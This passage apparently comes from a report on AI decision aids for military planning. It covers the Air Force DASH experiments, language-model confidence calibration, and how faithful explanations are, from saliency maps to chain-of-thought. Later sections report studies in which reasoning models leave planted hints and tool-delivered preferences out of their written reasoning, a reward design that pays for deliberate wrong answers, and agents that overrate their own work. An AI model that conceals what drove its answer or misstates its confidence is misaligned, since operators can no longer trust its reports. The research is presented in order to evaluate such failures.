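Each plan's score was a points total, not a probability of success. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. As described, plans earned no points for taking the objective. After human feedback, the best version scored an average of 3.4% below a human expert, but the tool's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, probably because each unit kept its opening order for the whole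 battle. A commander who cared most about preserving the force would have ranked the methods differently.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams wrote planning tools in about two weeks. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre, tried the tools in simulated fights.

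| | Task | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given unit or object | The same staff without AI, then with it | Seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July | Choose the best available weapon for a target | People alone against people with tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Errors on par with people's; some plans unworkable |
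| DASH-3, September | Draw up whole courses of action | Tools against people | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

An Air Force release reposted by MilitarySpot describes the DASH-1 task, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the results. The US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

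Reports of the tools' speed in DASH-2 differ. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan from figures given by Major General Robert Claude, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the tools were sixteen times faster. Accounts of the plans' quality also differ in emphasis. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported accuracy on par with people's. Claude said that not all the plans were completely viable and the errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. Both accounts can be true, since people also make unworkable plans.

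According to Henley, one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If so, a single flaw caused about two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations, and asking the tool for more plans would have repeated the flaw.

Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff can read that many, so they depend on the tool's ranking, and the top-ranked plan among many tends to look better than it is. Suppose all 300 plans have a true 60% chance of success and the tool simulates each one 100 times. The top plan will score about 74% by luck alone. New simulations of that plan would correct the overestimate, but they would not reveal that a plan ranked first because the simulator left out the weather.

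In DASH-3, six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool achieved 97%, while people typically achieved 48%. Henley gives no figures for the other tools and does not say how many plans the percentages are based on.

Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the narrative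 passages for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or says whether they knew which plans came from software. If experienced planners disagree as much as those in *MA-Bench* did, the choice of judges could change both percentages. A viable plan is one that could work, so the 97% is not the probability of beating the enemy.

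The accounts also don't report whether the tools flagged their own bad plans. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but a plan can contain nothing invented and still be unworkable. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, 3 of them bad. If it gives the bad ones low confidence, staff can check just a handful, but if it gives all 100 the same high confidence, they have to check every plan and lose much of the time saved.

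Later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force chained together tools that identify objects, tools that match forces to them and tools that generate plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH in 2026 but gives no figures for accuracy or viability.

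### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Some planning tools use language models, and staff also query these models directly. Developers can get a confidence figure from a model's token probabilities, by prompting the model for one, by measuring agreement between repeated answers, or through special training.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product

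$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the chance that it would write those exact words, which is different from the chance that they are true. If a model always answers that a convoy went north, but in three equally likely wordings, each wording has a probability of only one third. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because the calculation multiplies together the probabilities of more words.

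A higher answer probability can even indicate that a language model is more likely to be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested openly available Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In the smaller model, a higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. Commercial providers also often withhold token probabilities.

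A user can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to early 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly all its answers.

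A newer model's estimates of its chances of success were much less accurate on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model's stated chances averaged 62%, but it solved 9 (10%). Some of this gap was due to the study's design, since a model that picks the problems it rates as solvable will tend to pick those where it has overestimated its chances.

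The model's stated probabilities still helped to rank the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A staff with a similar tool could use its percentages to decide which plan to examine first, but not as literal probabilities.

### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers match. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, compares the meanings of the answers instead of their wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it in three steps.

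1. Generate five answers to the question, with some randomness.
2. Have a second model group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy, with each group's share of the answers as its probability.

If all five answers mean that the convoy went north, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. If four mean that it went north and one means that it went south, the entropy is 0.72 bits.

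The judge that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes, such as treating "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is open to light vehicles" as equivalent when the difference is critical for a tank company. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses judges that confuse some pairs of meanings more than others, and finds that this pattern affects how accurately anyone can estimate the entropy, even when the error rates are known.

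Comparing repeated answers, like comparing repeated simulations, cannot reveal a mistake that all of them contain. *The Confidence Manifold* found that on questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 when all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer.

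Reasoning seems to make such shared errors more common. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. An operator using a reasoning model would see fewer errors, but disagreement between answers would be less likely to reveal those that remained.

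### Training that rewards calibration

Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, this encourages guessing, because a guess can only gain points. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a different reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The term it subtracts is the Brier score. For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

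$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The average score is highest when the model states $q = p$, and that maximum grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model scores 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that using the negative log-likelihood as the penalty, although it is also a proper scoring rule, can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ if it answered honestly, but would score zero if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer never scores better on average than an honest attempt. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

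All of this training needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and most plans, unlike mathematics problems, do not have them. If developers used a simulator to mark plans, the model would learn to predict success in the simulator, and its predictions would inherit the simulator's mistaken assumptions about the enemy.

### Long answers

A single percentage for a long answer is as ambiguous as one for a plan. If a staff paper contains 40 independent statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, then on average 98% of the statements will be right, but the chance that all 40 are right is only about 45%, and neither figure accounts for what the paper leaves out.

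Omissions are the main problem. *MA-Bench* tests mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Twenty models read invented crisis files of ten to twelve documents each and wrote briefs. Another model marked the briefs against experts' lists of required points. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs included 58% of the required points that one document stated outright, but only 33% of those the model had to infer. At least 60% of the missed points were absent from the briefs, and under 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. Scoring the confidence of each sentence would miss most of these failures, because an omitted point has no sentence to score.

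The briefs also presented doubtful information as fact. The files marked some reports as unconfirmed, and the experts listed specific mistakes, such as treating one of those reports as established. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, models made the listed mistakes 44% of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so these results do not show whether a human staff would do better.

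In *WARBENCH* (2026), models made better decisions in conventional wars between states than in urban fighting, hybrid warfare or contests between very unequal forces. A confidence figure calibrated on conventional wars could therefore be too high for the other types of conflict.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, each depending on the results so far. Uncertainty accumulates over these actions, as it does between a sensor and the map. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. But an agent can still complete its task after a wrong step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents may retry a failed step or change their approach, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities for the steps do not combine into a calibrated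 probability for the task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to summarize an agent's confidence across the steps of a task: the last step's confidence, the average and the lowest. If an early step has 40% confidence and the other nine have 95%, these give 95%, about 90% and 40%, respectively. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent estimates at every step the chance that the whole task will succeed. This is closer to what a commander wants to know, but developers need finished tasks with known outcomes to calibrate the estimate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that these are slow and costly to collect.

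AI agents have greatly overestimated how likely their own work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had them review the finished work and estimate how likely it was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
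| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Consulting several models gave false reassurance. On 87% of the tasks, the three models' estimates of their chances before starting all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

Telling the reviewing models to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks to which they gave a 70% or higher chance of success from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so rescaling the original estimates would have corrected them better. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad work, though with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. A military staff could ask a model how a plan would fail instead of whether it is sound, but these results come from software, where tests show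 whether the work was correct.

### Fluent and hedged wording

An operator who sees no confidence percentage can still judge an answer by its wording. A firm, well-organised paragraph from a human staff officer suggests that the officer knows the subject, because it is hard to write one without that knowledge. A language model can produce such a paragraph with or without it. In one *MA-Bench* brief, the model wrote "willing regional partners" where the file had named seven governments. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues remark that this would trouble a staff that had to plan from the brief, but not a reader judging fluency.

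Reasons can reassure readers in the same way. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that tools at DASH-2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions. The article does not compare decisions made with and without the reasons, so battle managers may have become more confident in bad recommendations as well as good ones. It also does not show whether the reasons described how the tools had actually produced the rankings.

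Hedges such as "possibly" or "this is unconfirmed" help only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the model hedges 8 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Unhedged answers are then right 90% of the time and hedged ones 40%, so a reader who checks the hedged answers first will find most of the errors. If the model instead hedges 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, both groups are right 80% of the time, and the wording gives the reader no reason to trust the unhedged answers more.

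## Methods of explanation and whether they describe the model truthfully

Reasons like those the DASH-2 tools gave deserve an operator's confidence only if they accurately describe how the model reached its output. How to test this depends on what the operator asked. Finding out which part of an image influenced the model takes a different method from finding out why a plan avoids the northern bridge, and the methods fail in different ways.

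### What in the image mattered?

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its importance to the label. The simplest version uses the gradient:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $M_i$ measures how much that score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, weights each coarse feature map from a late layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds the weighted maps together. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls, so it requires no access to the network's internals.

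Suppose a model labels a drone image "launcher", and the heat map explaining that label highlights the launch tubes. This would reassure an analyst, even though it may not show how the model chose the label. The tubes have sharp edges, so a program that only traced edges would highlight them too.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described the trained network should have changed completely. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as the signal travels back through the network, stayed the same. In the second,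 they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the objects.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Randomising the model's weights scrambled which pixels the resulting map showed as counting for the label and which against it, but the outline of a bird in one test photograph remained visible, so anyone judging by eye would have thought the map was fine.

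These tests can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful. A failure can also be disputed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

Another approach deletes pixels in order, starting with those the saliency map highlights most. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. But its confidence may fall simply because it never trained on images with grey squares in them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that affect the result, including the size of the deleted patches and what replaces them. It also cites a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who retrained the network after each deletion so that images with deleted pixels were no longer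 unfamiliar to it. In that benchmark, several saliency methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

Newer networks have made it harder to choose a method. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight image networks and ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest point of the saliency map fell within a box around the object. The average correlation between networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM came first on an older convolutional network and last on one of the recent transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) likewise found no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformer, and reported that a common faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise. A contractor who replaces the network behind a targeting display therefore has to validate the display's saliency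 maps again.

Ranking maps by whether they highlight the object is also valid only if the network relies on the object. If it has learned to use the background instead, a faithful map would highlight the background and score badly.

### How much did each part contribute?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features or regions of an image, and the winnings are the model's score. If $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the features in $S$, the share of feature $i$ is

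$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a tool gives a 30% chance that a clearing is a launch site. Fresh vehicle tracks alone would raise that to 50%, a radar emission alone to 40%, and both together to 90%. The tracks add 20 points if they come first and 50 if they come second, so

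$$\phi_{\text{tracks}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(50-30) + (90-40)] = 35, \qquad \phi_{\text{radar}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(40-30)+(90-50)] = 25.$$

The shares add up to the full rise of 60 points, but 30 of those points appear only when both clues are present, and the method gives half of them to each clue. A commander who saw "tracks 35, radar 25" could not tell that losing either clue would lower the estimate to 50% or less.

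Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied Shapley values to eight networks trained on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles. They treated the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground as three players and replaced missing regions with noise. The ground's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50% across the networks. In the most accurate network, which identified 98% of test images correctly, the ground received 50% and the vehicle 27%, apparently because the network had learned which background went with which vehicle.

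An experiment that does not use Shapley values supports this. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every MSTAR image, leaving a thin frame of ground, and trained a modern network on what remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, where guessing would get 10%. The ground therefore contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, though a network given the whole image does not necessarily use it. Shaya's tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, give better evidence of whether networks use the background. A network trained on whole images scored 96.8% in familiar scenes and 22.8% in new ones. One trained on the vehicles alone scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so including the background in training had lowered accuracy there. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images extracted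 even more information from the background than the ordinary network did.

Developers can act on such findings. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target* (2023) describes a training method that cut the ground's Shapley share in six networks from 24–44% to under 10%.

One weakness of Shapley values is that they require scores for combinations of features that may never occur. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, object that the standard method assumes independent features. In a radar image, the shadow depends on the vehicle's shape, so no radar would produce an image of a vehicle with its shadow replaced by noise, and the network's score for such an image means little.

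The other weakness is that effects can cancel out. Take an airspace tool that gives every track with a friendly code a priority of 1, whatever its speed. Without a code, fast tracks get 4 and slow ones, usually birds, get 0. A slow track with a friendly code appears, and the tool gives it a 1. The code alone settles this, since changing the speed would make no difference. If all four combinations are equally common, the average priority is 1.5, the average for tracks with a code is 1, and the average for slow tracks is 0.5. The Shapley values are

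$$\phi_{\text{code}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1-1.5)+(1-0.5)] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{speed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.5-1.5)+(1-1)] = -0.5.$$

Shapley values can give no credit to the feature that decided a case and all of it to an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows how to build any number of classifiers in which the only relevant feature scores zero. This can happen even when the values are computed correctly, because they describe how each feature changes an average over many tracks, while the operator wants to know about a particular track.

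### What similar cases has the model seen?

Software can also explain a model's output with examples. It compares the network's internal features for a new image with those of stored training images and displays the closest matches, perhaps three launchers photographed the year before. An analyst can judge the resemblance without knowing any mathematics.

Ordinarily the software looks up these examples after the network has chosen its label, so they need not have played any part in the choice. Prototype networks, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, build the comparison into the calculation. The network learns a set of typical parts from its training images, measures how strongly each appears in the new image, and adds up the results:

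$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j.$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity to part $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is that part's weight for class $c$. For example, similarities of 0.9 to a stored launch tube (weight 5) and 0.4 to a wheel arrangement (weight 2) give "launcher" a score of $0.9 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.3$.

The sum is faithful by construction, but it relies on a neural network's measure of similarity, which may not match what a person would call similar. The network might rate two radar images as similar because the grass in them is alike. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image changes a person can barely see, such as those from compression, can alter the matches. The system also always finds a nearest example, even for an entirely new type of vehicle, so the display has to show how near that example is. In a coalition, the best example may be a classified image that a partner's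 analyst is not allowed to see.

### What would change the answer?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would produce a different output. For an input $x$ with label $f(x)$, the software searches for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change. For example, a tool labels an air track "attack aircraft" and adds that it would have written "transport" at 350 knots instead of 420. If the operator knows that the radar's speed estimate can be off by 100 knots, the label rests on a doubtful measurement.

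Preece and Cerutti describe a case in which more information could have changed the answer. Cameras over a marketplace detect apparent violence. The system retrieves recent sound recordings, which contain rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. Preece and Cerutti propose that every explanation include three layers. The first traces the output to features of the video and sound, the second justifies the interpretation, and the third gives assurance that the system has accounted for alternatives such as harmless and aggressive intent. Recipients would view the layers they need, since an auditor and a watch officer want different amounts of detail.

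A single input usually has many counterfactuals, and the choice of $d$ determines which one the operator sees. Some describe impossible situations, such as a loaded tanker aircraft that weighs less than its fuel. With images, the smallest change that flips the label is often a scatter of faint pixel changes, which explains nothing to a person and can be used to manipulate the input. Even a sensible counterfactual is dangerous if the enemy obtains it, because an enemy who reads "it would have passed as a truck with a canvas cover" learns how to disguise the vehicle.

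### Why this plan and not that one?

A commander comparing courses of action rarely wants a full account of one plan. The useful question contrasts two of them. If the software scores each plan on separate objectives and adds the scores with weights $w_k$, the answer is the difference, term by term:

$$\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B) = \sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k).$$

Take two invented plans for seizing a crossing, scored out of 100 on each objective.

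| Objective | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 | 90 | 60 | +12 |
| Avoiding own losses | 0.4 | 60 | 65 | −2 |
| Protecting civilians | 0.2 | 50 | 80 | −6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 70 | 66 | +4 |

Plan A scores higher than Plan B only on speed and lower on every other criterion. Moving just 0.07 of the weight from speed to protecting civilians would put Plan B ahead. Staff who saw only the totals, 70 against 66, would not know that the ranking depended on a value judgment someone had entered on a settings page.

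When the alternative is not on the list, the software can construct it. For example, if an officer asks why the plan avoids the northern bridge, the software can add the rule "use the northern bridge", plan again, and compare the result with the original. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, want staff to be able to correct proposed courses of action and forbid particular moves. Software that could do this would already have most of the functions needed to answer such questions.

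The breakdown is faithful only if the tool ranks plans by adding up these scores. Even then, the scores can reflect a simulator's mistaken assumptions about the enemy. A language model that drafts plans directly does not add up scores. If an officer asks why its plan avoids the bridge, the model will write a reason that may have had no influence on the plan.

### What reasoning did the model follow?

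Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose a staff officer asks which bridge the enemy will use, and the files include a note from the commander that favours the northern one. The model writes about terrain and road capacity and concludes "northern". If the note was decisive but the reasoning never mentions it, the staff will think the model reached the commander's view independently.

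In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a model's written reasoning is faithful only if the conclusion depends on the written steps and the steps include every critical factor. A step fails the first requirement if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. They also ask for sound logic, though they concede that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one.

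#### Experiments with planted hints

Few users can trace a model's internal workings, so most tests plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a large test of this kind on 12 openly available reasoning models.

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with one of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer.
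3. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. A judge then read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the hint.

The models switched in 10,276 cases. The main judge, another language model, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was only weakly related to their size. A second procedure, which searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Five of the hints allow a comparison.

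| The hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

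The gap for the professor probably arises because the word search counted any mention of an expert, while the main judge counted only reasoning that relied on one. A developer who reported only the 97.3% would make it look as if the models almost always disclose when they defer to authority, which is the influence a commander in a headquarters should worry about most.

The wording of the hints also affects how often models acknowledge them. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young later found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, at least partly because the hints in that study were more explicit.

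An operator who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint than one who also sees the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Command software that hides the reasoning to save screen space would hide most of these mentions from the operator.

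#### Influences that arrive in retrieved documents

In command software, most of what influences a model would come from the files and databases it consults, and little from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They told each model about a person's preference, such as a political leaning, using identical words either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

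All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. The experiment dealt with personal preferences, so it does not show that models would be as likely to leave out an intelligence report that influenced them. It does suggest that the usual tests, which put hints in the user's message, give too favourable a picture of software that retrieves documents.

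Reading the reasoning did little to help catch these cases either. A second model scored transcripts for signs of tailoring. Its detection score rose by no more than 0.02, to between 0.71 and 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5), when it could read the reasoning as well as the answer. The score did not detectably improve for preferences that came from a tool.

#### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

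Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. Allowing the models more computation raised the share of hints they acknowledged to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being named in them, in which case the steps are part of what causes the answer.

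That distinction is important to researchers but is little help to the officer with the two bridges. The reasoning about terrain may have shaped the answer and still omit the commander's note, the one thing the officer would have wanted to discount. The officer can check for this directly by removing the note and asking again several times. If the answer changes to the southern bridge, the note mattered, even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

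### What sources support this?

Citations seem to be the easiest kind of explanation to check. The software retrieves documents, the language model writes an answer from them, and each statement links to a passage. A reader or a second model can then check whether the passage supports the statement.

A cited document can be real and relevant without supporting the statement that cites it. For example, a brief might state that a bridge can carry tanks and cite an engineer's report that the bridge carried tanks before the spring floods. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four search engines built on language models and found that citations fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences. Those systems are now several generations old, but a staff can run the same check on its own tool by sampling a few dozen statements.

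A cited passage can also support a statement that the model got from somewhere else. For example, the model might draw on its training data to conclude that a bridge is sound, then find a document that agrees. The citation is then good evidence about the bridge but an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer. This may not matter to an operator who cares only about the bridge, but it becomes a problem when the files don't cover a question and the model gives an equally confident answer.

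Instructing a model to attribute its information does not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues told their models to give the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. They compared how often answers followed preferences from tools and preferences from the user without any recorded decision to do so. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two rates on seven of the 15 models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

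### Interpretable models or explanations of opaque ones

Much of this trouble comes from explaining a model after the fact, and the alternative is to use a model simple enough to read. A warning rule might give a site 3 points for an active radar, 2 for vehicles moving towards the border and 1 for a recent resupply, and raise an alert when the total reaches 4. Anyone can recalculate the score by hand, and the explanation cannot differ from the model because the rule itself is the explanation.

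Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use only models of this kind. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. Tomsett and colleagues take the argument seriously but point out that it would rule out neural networks, which do best on images, sound, video and ordinary language, where nobody can write down the useful features by hand. Coalitions collect these kinds of data. The warning rule also needs something to decide that a radar is active, and if a neural network does that, the warning still depends on an opaque model.

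An interpretable model can be less accurate than an opaque one and still be the better choice if its users catch enough of its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and an interpretable one makes 80. If operators who read the interpretable model's reasons catch half of its mistakes, 40 remain and it is the better choice. If they catch a quarter, 60 remain and it is worse, even before counting any correct outputs that they wrongly reject. The models must also be compared on data from the place where the system will be used. In Shaya's tests, the opaque network scored 96.8%, which would have beaten almost any interpretable rule, but it scored only 22.8% in new scenes.

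The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) backed both approaches in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built prototype systems. Some extracted explanations from deep networks, others used models with a readable structure, and others fitted a simple model to the behaviour of an opaque one. The teams tested their systems on analysing large collections of data, such as images and video, and on controlling simulated autonomous systems. Another team studied the psychology of explanation. The programme released much of the software as a public toolkit.

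Gunning, the programme's former manager, and colleagues summed up its results in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. Working through an explanation could take so much effort that users did worse. Some teams found that training a model to produce explanations made it more accurate, although the programme had started from the common view that more explainable models are less accurate. This finding weakens the case for accepting an opaque model by default, but it does not show that a readable model would be as accurate on radar images.

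### Why is the model uncertain?

A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty shows the operator that the model lacks the knowledge to handle an input reliably, but not why. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the input may contain a feature that is new to the model, or may combine familiar features in a new way. In 2020, they wrote that research on this problem had barely begun.

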